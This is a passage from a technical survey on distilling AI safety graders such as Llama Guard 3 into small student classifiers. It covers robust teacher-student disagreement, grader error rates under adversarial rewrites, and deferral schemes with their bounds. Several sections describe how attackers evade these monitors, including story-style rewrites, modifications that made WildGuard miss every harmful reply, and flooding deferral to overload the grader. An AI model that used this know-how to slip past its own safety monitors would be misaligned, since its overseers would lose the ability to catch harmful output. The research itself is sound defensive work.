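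If the reachable inputs form a disc, no fixed number of queries is enough, because the rule's boundary can cut off a sliver between any two tested points. If the tester may also count edits up to 1% too large, on the order of 30 queries per input are enough. Such tolerance doesn't help with classifiers that flag a single point and pass everything else. A tester would have to query exactly that point to find it, even though this class has a VC dimension of only 1.

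Agreement between two classifiers is harder to certify than the stability of one. Two linear rules can agree on all four corners of the diamond and still disagree along part of an edge, because their boundaries cross it at different places. If each rule's verdict is constant across the four corners, and the two rules' verdicts match, then the rules agree on the whole diamond. Checking each classifier's stability separately can therefore certify agreement, but only on messages where neither verdict changes.

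### Equal accuracy doesn't imply agreement

*Careful What You Wish For* (2022), which studies copying a model by querying it, measures the copy's accuracy and agreement separately. Accuracy is the share of the copy's predictions that are correct. Agreement is the share that match the original model's predictions, right or wrong.

The difference matters even when both models are accurate. Suppose a student and a grader each choose between two verdicts and are each correct on 90% of messages. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so their disagreement rate can range from 0%, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if their mistakes never overlap. In general, the disagreement rate lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum.

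### Faithful distillation on images

In *Faithful Knowledge Distillation*, Lamb, Brunel and colleagues (2023) measured robust disagreement directly in image classifiers. They call an image an adversarial disagreement example if the student and teacher agree on it but differ on some altered image within a distance ε of it.

Their main score, distillation agreement, is the share of test images on which the two networks agree and keep agreeing under every permitted change. Robust disagreement is 100% minus that score. They couldn't check every change, so they searched for disagreements in 50 small steps, each altering the pixels to push the student's output away from the teacher's verdict. The robust disagreement figures are therefore lower limits.

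They trained a robust teacher on each of three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. From each teacher they distilled four students, which were between 38% and 53% smaller than the teacher. One student used ordinary distillation, and two used ARD and RSLAD. The last used faithful distillation, which, like AdaAD, compares the two networks on the same altered image. The table gives the robust disagreement that the search found:

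| Images | Largest change per pixel | Ordinary | ARD | RSLAD | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.025 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 31.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 23.6% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 40% | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58% | 39% | 38% | 29% |

For tiny changes to the digits, the four students look almost the same. For larger changes, the ordinary student disagrees with its teacher about three times as often as the other three do. A test on unaltered images would have missed most of this difference.

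The CIFAR-10 results are all whole percentages, which suggests that the search covered only about 100 images. If so, a gap of a few points between students could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 58% and 29% is too large for that.

Lamb and colleagues also calculated upper limits, though for the difference in confidence between the networks and not for their verdicts. Their method works in three steps:

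1. Each unit in the network applies a simple bent function to its input. Replace this function with two straight lines, one always above it and one always below.
2. Use those lines to calculate a range that must contain the network's confidence in each class, whatever permitted change the image undergoes. Do this for the teacher and the student separately.
3. Take the largest possible gap between a value in the teacher's range and a value in the student's.

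For example, suppose the teacher's confidence that an image shows a 3 stays between 0.80 and 0.95, and the student's stays between 0.70 and 0.90. Their confidences then never differ by more than 0.25. Both confidences also stay above one half, so the two networks always give the same verdict.

The limit can be very loose, because the last step doesn't account for both networks receiving the same altered image. A perfect copy of this teacher would also have a range of 0.80 to 0.95, so the method would give a limit of 0.15 even though the true difference is zero.

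On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the average limits for the faithful student were close together. The search found a difference in confidence of 0.041, and the certificate guaranteed a difference of at most 0.094. With changes of up to 0.2, the figures were 0.118 and 0.884. On CIFAR-10, at 16/255 and above, the certified limit was at least 0.999 for every student. The largest possible difference is 1, so these certificates gave almost no information about how well the students imitated their teachers.

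On Fashion-MNIST, the search ranked the RSLAD student higher, while the certificates mostly ranked the faithful student higher. For three sample images, which student came out ahead depended on whether the search took 1, 10, 25 or 50 steps. A stronger search could therefore change the ranking.

These 2023 results show that robust disagreement can be measured and that training can reduce it, but they don't provide an estimate for safety graders. The students were about half the size of their teachers, while the DistilBERT student of da Cruz Filho and colleagues is about 1/120 the size of Llama Guard 3.

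### Students of Llama Guard 3

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report the most detailed results for a distilled safety grader. They trained student models on about 97,000 prompts labelled by Llama Guard 3, then tested them on a benchmark of 6,361 prompts whose labels don't come from the teacher. The benchmark includes 600 harmless prompts and a "stress" set of 3,000 prompts with hostile phrasing, taken from the public collection ALERT.

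The table compares the teacher with two of its students. The F1 score is an average over seven categories of harm. In the last column, a prompt counts as blocked if the model assigned it to any category.

| Model | Parameters | F1 on the stress set | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.588 | 4.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 0.568 | 3.8% | 70.8% |
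| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 0.618 | 10.3% | 77.1% |

The students score about the same as both teachers on the stress set, and the differences are within the margin of error. The 95% interval is 0.566 to 0.610 for the main teacher and 0.594 to 0.641 for DistilBERT. The second teacher, a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 used as a backup labeller, scored 0.598.

That is encouraging evidence about hostile phrasing in general. But the prompts were in ALERT before these students existed, so nobody chose them for their effect on a student. They can't show how many prompts a sender could find by testing against a student.

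The scores also put only very loose bounds on the average disagreement between teacher and student. The teacher passed 1,520 harmful prompts and blocked 29 harmless ones, while the Qwen student passed 1,683 and blocked 23. The two models disagree on 169 prompts (2.7% of the benchmark) if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, and on 3,255 (51%) if their mistakes never overlap. For DistilBERT, the range is 3.7% to 46%.

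The true figures are probably nearer the bottom of these ranges, because the students learned from the teacher's verdicts. The stronger models also all did badly on the same categories, such as harmful advice, though two models can do equally badly on a category but misjudge different prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues already ran the teacher and the students on the whole benchmark, so comparing their verdicts prompt by prompt would give the true figures without any new calls to the grader.

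Some categories of harm are rare in the data, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted errors on them up to 12 times as heavily. When they removed this weighting from one small student, the share of harmful prompts it blocked fell from 49% to 26%, and the share of harmless prompts it blocked fell from 17% to 9%. The weighting makes sense for catching harm, but a student trained with it is no longer simply minimising its disagreement with the teacher, because the weighting trades more false alarms for fewer misses.

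Compression can also change a student after training. To run the Qwen student on an ordinary processor, the researchers stored its weights with 8 bits each. Its F1 score on the main test set fell from 0.503 to 0.467, probably because some borderline verdicts flipped. The teacher was also compressed, to 4-bit weights, when it labelled the training data. An agreement test should therefore use the exact versions of both models that matter in practice.

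### A student of seven graders

Jeon and colleagues trained their students on the majority vote of seven graders, which often disagreed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.23 across all 563,000 training rows, each a prompt with a chatbot's response. For one family of multi-turn attacks it was 0.095, barely better than chance.

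Graders don't always disagree this much. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), three large graders, including Llama Guard 3, reached a kappa of at least 0.6 on four sets of 200 items, and 0.436 on a fifth. Jeon and colleagues' seven graders were more varied, with some looking for compliance with the request and others checking the response against a list of hazards.

To get cleaner labels, Jeon and colleagues made a second training set with only the rows that either no grader or at least five of the seven graders called harmful. This removed 45% of the rows and raised kappa to 0.805.

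Part of that increase comes from the selection itself. Suppose seven graders each call 30% of rows harmful at random, so their kappa is 0. If we keep only the rows with no harmful votes or at least five, about 11% of the rows remain, and kappa on those rows is about 0.62. The votes are still random, but the filter removed most of the rows where they conflict. So a kappa of 0.805 after filtering is weak evidence that the remaining labels are correct.

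The filter also removes the rows that are most informative about where the panel's verdict changes. The majority changes between three and four harmful votes, so one changed vote can flip the label of a row with three or four. In the rows that remain, if all seven graders voted, flipping a "safe" label takes at least four changed votes, and flipping a "harmful" label takes at least two. The student therefore has to extrapolate from clear examples to borderline text, where a small edit is most likely to change the panel's verdict.

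A held-out test set filtered the same way would hide errors on contested rows. If a student disagreed with the panel on 1% of uncontested rows and 30% of contested ones, the filtered test would show 1% disagreement, but disagreement on the original mix of rows would be about 14%.

On test rows where the graders mostly agreed, filtering raised the F1 score of the 150-million-parameter student from 0.800 to 0.853, and that of a 400-million-parameter student from 0.851 to 0.900. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels limit performance more than the students' architecture does. But contested rows may also be harder to classify, so a higher score without them doesn't show that noise was the main problem.

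On the full held-out set of 42,899 responses, the smaller student missed 42% of the harmful responses, the larger one missed 15%, and Llama Guard 4 missed 66%. The larger student achieved its lower miss rate by flagging far more text, and only 30% of what it flagged was labeled harmful.

Those labels describe the prompts, not the responses that the students judged. Jeon and colleagues took them from two public benchmarks and did not relabel the responses. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the row can still have a "harmful" label, and a student that correctly calls the refusal safe is then scored as wrong.

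The published scores are also hard to reconcile with this description. The larger student flagged 13.4% of the rows. If 30.4% of those flags were correct and they covered 85.4% of the harmful rows, only about 4.8% of all rows were labeled harmful. But 1,200 of the 1,400 source prompts come from AILuminate, a benchmark that da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe as unsafe by construction, so prompt labels should have marked most rows as harmful. It isn't clear which labels produced the scores, so the miss rates are weak evidence of how well these students detect harm.

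Neither project reports how often a student agrees with its teacher on held-out text. Some newer students aren't trained to agree fully with their teachers, so a disagreement may be an improvement. Islam and colleagues train their student on the datasets' own labels as well as on the teacher's output. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a small guard for AI agents that operate phone apps. The guard first learns from Gemini 3.8 Flash's outputs on 21,605 steps, and reinforcement learning then adjusts its decisions to match separate annotations.

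### How graders compare with people

Most published studies of graders under attack measure the grader's errors against human labels, not a student's disagreement with the grader.

*Know Thy Judge* tested four graders on 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. It then tested them again on rewritten versions of the replies. A person who relabelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The researchers also modified the replies deliberately to fool the graders, in three different ways, leaving the harmful content in place. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each grader missed:

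| Grader | Original replies | Rewritten as a story | Worst of three deliberate modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Style alone had its largest effect on the HarmBench grader, whose miss rate rose by 24 percentage points. That is 12 more misses on only 50 harmful replies, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The deliberate modifications clearly affected WildGuard, which missed one of the 50 original replies and all 50 modified ones. WildGuard was also the most accurate of the four graders on the original replies, so accuracy on ordinary text was a poor guide to performance under attack. A stronger version of one modification raised the HarmBench grader's miss rate to 94%, although that grader had looked the most robust in the main comparison.

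These figures also show how much robust risk and robust disagreement can differ for real graders. If the permitted edits include these modifications, WildGuard changes its verdict on almost every harmful reply it normally catches. A student that copied WildGuard perfectly would have zero robust disagreement but would miss all 50 modified replies. A student that still caught them would detect harm better but have higher robust disagreement.

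*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a much larger test, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open chatbots, using 100 harmful requests, and had one grader screen the replies. People then labelled only the replies that the grader flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they judged 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the grader was wrong about more than three quarters of the replies it flagged.

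The researchers then tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench grader's accuracy on direct requests was 45% for one chatbot's replies and 58% for another's. Changing the cut-off for calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. The researchers checked this using AUROC, the chance that a grader rates a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. The JailJudge grader's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on one chatbot, where 0.5 is chance.

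Graders can perform near chance on this subset and still be accurate overall, because the screening removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the replies to an attack. If 90% of replies are refusals that a grader always labels correctly, and it is right on 57% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 96%. This may explain much of the gap between these results and the high accuracy that grader developers report. But whether an attack counts as a success depends on the difficult replies, so the low figure is the relevant one for measuring attacks.

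Some of the errors may also reflect different definitions of harm. The people labelling the replies counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply with the request, even if its instructions would not have worked. A grader with a narrower definition would disagree with some of their labels without misreading the replies.

In the same study, the four graders were almost unanimous but mostly wrong on several of the harmful requests, which is another reason to distrust filtering by agreement. Their averaged scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either. Voting among graders, like voting among students, only corrects errors that the voters don't share. Jeon and colleagues' uncontested rows could therefore include some that the whole panel got wrong.

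Selecting text by a grader's verdict also picks out the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. An attack that generates many replies and counts as successful after one flag can therefore look much stronger than it is. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

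In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), language models used as safety evaluators agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, but every evaluator scored below 60% on self-harm.

*Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested graders on the same 520 prompt-reply pairs about finance with three different sets of criteria. Llama Guard 3 was right on 84.2% of the pairs with one set and 59.6% with another, so its verdict must have changed on at least 128 pairs. Changing the criteria after distillation could therefore create many disagreements between student and teacher.

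The accuracy of newer graders varied much less. Across the three sets, it varied by only 1.35 percentage points for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and by 0.76 for a grader Lim and colleagues trained for this purpose. Some verdicts may still have changed in ways that cancelled out in these figures. But the results for Llama Guard 3 and other older graders clearly shouldn't be taken to represent all graders now in use.

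### The missing measurement for safety text

None of these studies searches for text on which a distilled safety grader and its teacher give different verdicts, and no published study appears to have done so. The existing results can't fill this gap, because a teacher's error rate under attack doesn't show how often its student agrees with it. When an attack fools the teacher, the student may make the same mistake or give the correct verdict.

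Running the grader for a first measurement would be feasible. A search that tries 200 edits on each of 1,000 messages needs 200,000 grader verdicts, which take about 16 hours at 3.4 verdicts a second. The student's verdicts would take far less time.

The result would be a lower limit for one set of permitted edits, one version of the grader's instructions and one search method. The image experiments suggest reporting it for several numbers of edits per message, such as 10, 50 and 200. If the number of disagreements is still rising at 200, the true figure is probably much higher. If it has levelled off, the search has probably found most of the disagreements it can, though a different kind of search might find more.

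## Does it help if the student can pass doubtful inputs back to the grader?

Passing doubtful inputs back can help a lot, because the student then only has to detect when it might disagree with the grader, instead of agreeing with it on every input an attacker can reach. The grader grades the inputs that are passed back. Learning theorists call the student's refusal to answer abstention, and engineers call the arrangement deferral.

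Two quantities now matter. Let Q be the distribution of the messages that the student actually receives, attacks included:

Undetected disagreement = P[the student answers z, and h(z) ≠ g(z)], with z drawn from Q

False deferral = P[the student passes x back], with x drawn from D

A student that passes every input back has no undetected disagreement, but the grader still has to grade every input. The second quantity measures deferrals on D because nobody can limit deferrals on Q in advance. If every incoming message is an attack, the student may be right to pass them all back.

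### Comparing new messages with old ones

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed that a learner can keep both quantities low for any Q. They call this PQ learning, where P is the ordinary distribution, which we call D. The learner gets n ordinary messages with the grader's verdicts and n new messages without verdicts. It needs no perturbation set, since the attacker may send any text.

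Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a student that fits all the recorded verdicts.
2. Search the class for a second classifier that also fits all the recorded verdicts but disagrees with the student on as many new messages as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new messages, pass back every message on which the two differ. Repeat the search, counting only messages that the student still answers.
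4. Stop when no classifier disagrees on more than a share ε.

The grader that flags weapons and the student that flags threats agree on all ordinary messages. An attacker sends messages that name a weapon but contain no threat. The rule "flag weapons" fits all the recorded verdicts and disagrees with the student on the new messages, so Rejectron finds that rule and passes those messages back to the grader. Robust disagreement was 100% in this example, but undetected disagreement is zero, and the student still answers every ordinary message.

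The proof assumes that the grader belongs to the student's class. The grader fits its own recorded verdicts, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If the student disagreed with the grader on more than a fraction ε of the answered messages, the search could not have stopped.

False deferrals stay rare. The student never passes back a training message, because every classifier found in step 2 agrees with it on those messages. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new messages, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The deferral rule therefore uses at most 1/ε extra classifiers, which makes it simple enough that its deferral rate on fresh ordinary messages must be close to its rate of zero on the training messages. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the false deferral rate is at most d/(nε).

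When the two rates are set equal, each is √(d/n), ignoring constants, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner does much better. At that rate, a linear student with 1,000 features needs about 10 million verdicts to bring both rates to 1%, compared with 100,000 for ordinary learning. With constants included, the published theorem guarantees only that 10 million verdicts will keep false deferral below about 12% and undetected disagreement below about 23%.

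A version of the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the student, the training messages and the learner's code before choosing the new messages, because the learner decides which of them to pass back after they arrive. But the guarantee limits only the rate of undetected disagreements. If ε is 1%, up to 10,000 disagreements in a million messages could go undetected, and an attacker who needs just one success may get it.

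The extra classifiers also have to run on every message. If each uses 1% as much compute as the grader, 100 of them use as much as running the grader on every message. They would use much less as linear heads on one shared network.

Step 2 can be hard to compute too. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) proved that PQ learning is equivalent to learning with one-sided noise, which is believed to be hard even for simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for classes such as linear rules, but they rely on well-behaved training data. Training a neural network would only approximate the search. If it missed a classifier that fits the verdicts, the student could answer messages it should have passed back.

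### Why the student's own confidence is a weak trigger

A simpler design passes back any message that the student scores close to its cut-off. This may work well on ordinary traffic, where many mistakes are borderline cases, but an attacker can search for messages that the student misjudges but scores far from the cut-off. For example, the student that flags threats would probably score a message without threats well below the cut-off, so it would not pass the message back even if the grader would have flagged it.

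An attacker who finds one such message can send it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the attack. The second figure probably covers only the altered images, since they made up half of the test set and the network abstained on 24%. A simplified relative of Rejectron learned to tell the new images from the old ones and kept both errors and false deferrals low.

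The student's confidence is a reliable basis for deciding which inputs to pass back if the developer knows how closely the student matches the grader. Suppose both are linear rules through the origin, every input has length 1, and the student's weights are within 0.01 of the grader's. Their scores then differ by at most 0.01 on any input, so whenever the student's score is at least 0.02 from zero, the grader gives the same verdict.

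Klivans, Patel and colleagues use this idea in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026). Before any new messages arrive, their learner asks for labels on inputs of its choice to closely approximate the linear rule. It then rescales the remaining inputs and repeats until it can answer nearly all ordinary ones. This is efficient for every distribution, whereas they show that learning linear rules without such queries is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem. A developer who can call the grader can make these queries, but a real grader is not a linear rule.

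### When a grader fits the assumptions

PQ learning assumes that one fixed function labels both the old and the new messages. A deterministic grader is such a function as long as its instructions stay the same. The guarantee therefore applies directly to disagreement between the student and the grader, even if editing a message changes the grader's verdict.

The assumption that the student's class contains the grader is much less realistic. Suppose the best student disagrees with the grader on a share η of both the ordinary and the new messages. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can then guarantee both rates below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%. Rejectron comes close to this limit.

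But the attacker chooses the new messages, so η may be far higher on them. In the earlier example, the grader outputs "unsafe" only between 0.6 and 0.98, and its best threshold student disagrees with it on 2% of ordinary messages. If an attacker sends only messages at 0.99, the student flags them all, although the grader passes them. A threshold that passed them would also pass everything between 0.6 and 0.98, so it would fit the recorded verdicts badly. Rejectron therefore finds no good alternative, and undetected disagreement on these messages is 100%.

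A grader that samples its output breaks the assumption in another way. Rejectron can still work if each verdict is wrong with probability below one half, but the proof requires extra examples in proportion to d × n². Calling the grader three times per training message and recording the majority verdict may be more practical. If the grader gives its less likely verdict 2% of the time, that verdict is the majority only about 0.12% of the time.

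### Messages that arrive one at a time

Rejectron needs a batch of new messages to determine which to pass back. An operator could run it every night and remove harmful content afterwards, but a chatbot's filter has to respond immediately.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this stricter setting. In each round, the attacker either lets an ordinary message through or injects one of their own. The student answers or abstains, and then learns the correct verdict. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts only if the message was ordinary. Nobody tells the student which messages were injected.

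Thresholds show why abstention helps. In Littlestone's game, the opponent could force mistakes forever by asking about the middle of the remaining range. But after ten mistakes, fewer than one ordinary message in 1,000 falls inside that range, so a student that abstains there will pass few ordinary messages back to the grader.

For richer classes, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, measure the remaining uncertainty with a single number:

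Θ = the sum over k from 0 to d of β^k × ρ_k.

Here ρ_k is the probability that the classifiers not yet ruled out shatter k fresh ordinary messages, and β is an adjustable parameter. For each incoming message, the student calculates what Θ would become under each verdict. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the verdict that would leave Θ larger, so a mistake cuts Θ by at least a quarter.

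Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the student makes at most d × ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of false abstentions over T messages is at most 2T/β. With T = β = one billion and d = 1,001, the student makes at most about 72,000 mistakes, and the expected number of false abstentions is at most two, however many of the messages the attacker injects.

But computing Θ requires knowing the ordinary distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a student without this knowledge must do much worse, even when d = 1. Suppose a million messages arrive in 1,000 blocks of 1,000, each block has a different distribution, and one block chosen at random is the ordinary traffic. In their construction, any answer has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong until the block's one rare "unsafe" message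 appears, and often it never does. Any abstention has a one in 1,000 chance of falling in the ordinary block. Whatever the student does, its expected total of mistakes and false abstentions is on the order of 1,000, or √T.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. At the best trade-off between mistakes and false abstentions, their total over T messages grows as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT), where d is the VC dimension, and proved that this rate can't be improved in general. Ignoring constants, the total for a billion messages and d = 1,001 is about a million, or 0.1% of the traffic.

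This result assumes that the attacker chooses the injected messages in advance, but someone probing a live filter reacts to its answers. For linear rules on n features, Blanchard and colleagues also cover attackers who react, though their bound includes a factor of n⁵, which is 10¹⁵ for 1,000 features.

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) reduced the dependence to roughly n² and allowed verdicts that no student in the class can match. The method uses pairs of classifiers that enclose a possible student from above and below, and it answers only where the two agree. For linear rules and some neural networks, false abstentions and excess mistakes can both grow as T^(2/3), ignoring factors that depend on the class. Excess mistakes are those beyond what the best single student makes on the same messages, so an attacker can still do damage with messages that every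 student gets wrong.

### Learning only from the messages passed back

In the main versions of these models, the student sees the correct verdict on every message. For a distilled grader, that would require running the grader on all the traffic later, which reduces the delay but not the cost. Some of the papers also cover the case where the verdict is hidden after the student abstains, whereas with deferral the operator sees the grader's verdict only when the student abstains and passes the message back.

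Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) studied this arrangement in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, with a small device that can send hard cases to an accurate model on a server. Their learner keeps every candidate rule that it hasn't yet seen make a mistake. If all the remaining rules give the same output on a message, the learner gives that output. Otherwise, it passes the message back with a small probability p, as a spot check, and gives one of the candidates' verdicts the rest of the time.

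If p is 1%, a faulty candidate makes about 100 mistakes on average before a check catches one. For a finite set of candidates and any μ between 0 and 1, the learner can keep its mistakes to about T^μ and its excess deferrals to about T^(1−μ). Excess deferrals are those beyond the number made by the candidate that defers least while making no mistakes. These bounds hold even if an attacker picks every message after seeing the earlier answers.

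Random spot checks would also let an operator measure undetected disagreement on real traffic. If the grader checks 10,000 randomly chosen answers and disagrees with 12, the disagreement rate is about 0.12%, even if attackers wrote many of the messages. This works only if senders can't predict which answers the grader will check.

### What deferral costs, and how an attacker can raise the cost

Suppose the student uses 1% as much compute per message as the grader and passes back 5% of ordinary messages. Running the student on every message and the grader on that 5% takes 1% + 5% = 6% of the compute needed to run the grader on everything.

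An attacker can raise this by sending messages that the student passes back. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the share passed back can exceed its ordinary level by at most the share of traffic that the attacker has replaced. If the student passes back all of the attacker's messages, the costs are:

| Attacker's share of traffic | Messages passed back | Cost relative to grading everything |
|---|---|---|
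| 0% | 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 101% |

Passing messages back can therefore never cost much more than grading everything, but delay becomes a problem sooner. Llama Guard 4 is far too slow for the production filter that has to answer nine in ten calls within 100 milliseconds, so the filter would miss its target once the student passed back more than 10% of messages. An attacker who sends about 6% of the traffic could cause that.

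The grader may also run out of capacity. The operator then has to delay messages, block them or accept the student's verdict. Accepting it would let an attacker flood the grader and then send messages that the student misjudges. Limiting how many deferrals each sender can cause would make this harder, though an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

PQ learning and the injection models leave out this expense by counting abstentions on an attacker's messages as free. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives every abstention a fixed cost, which is closer to what an operator would pay. Its proof uses an idealised rule that always answers a message arriving at most k times as often as usual. Above that threshold, the rule abstains more often as the message becomes more common. With k = 10, it would pass back 99% of the copies of a message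 that had become 1,000 times as common. The rule depends on these frequencies, which an operator could only estimate.

### The grader's own errors remain

Deferral can at best reproduce the grader's verdicts with less compute. If the grader judges a harmful message safe, deferring to it doesn't help. For example, WildGuard judged all 50 modified harmful replies in *Know Thy Judge* safe, so a student that sent them back to WildGuard would have blocked none of them.

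Deferral can even replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. Suppose the student would flag a harmful message that the grader would allow. If the student defers because the message looks unusual, the message gets through. An operator who mainly wants to stop harm could block any message that either model flags, which would cause more false alarms, or send some of the doubtful messages to a person or a different grader.
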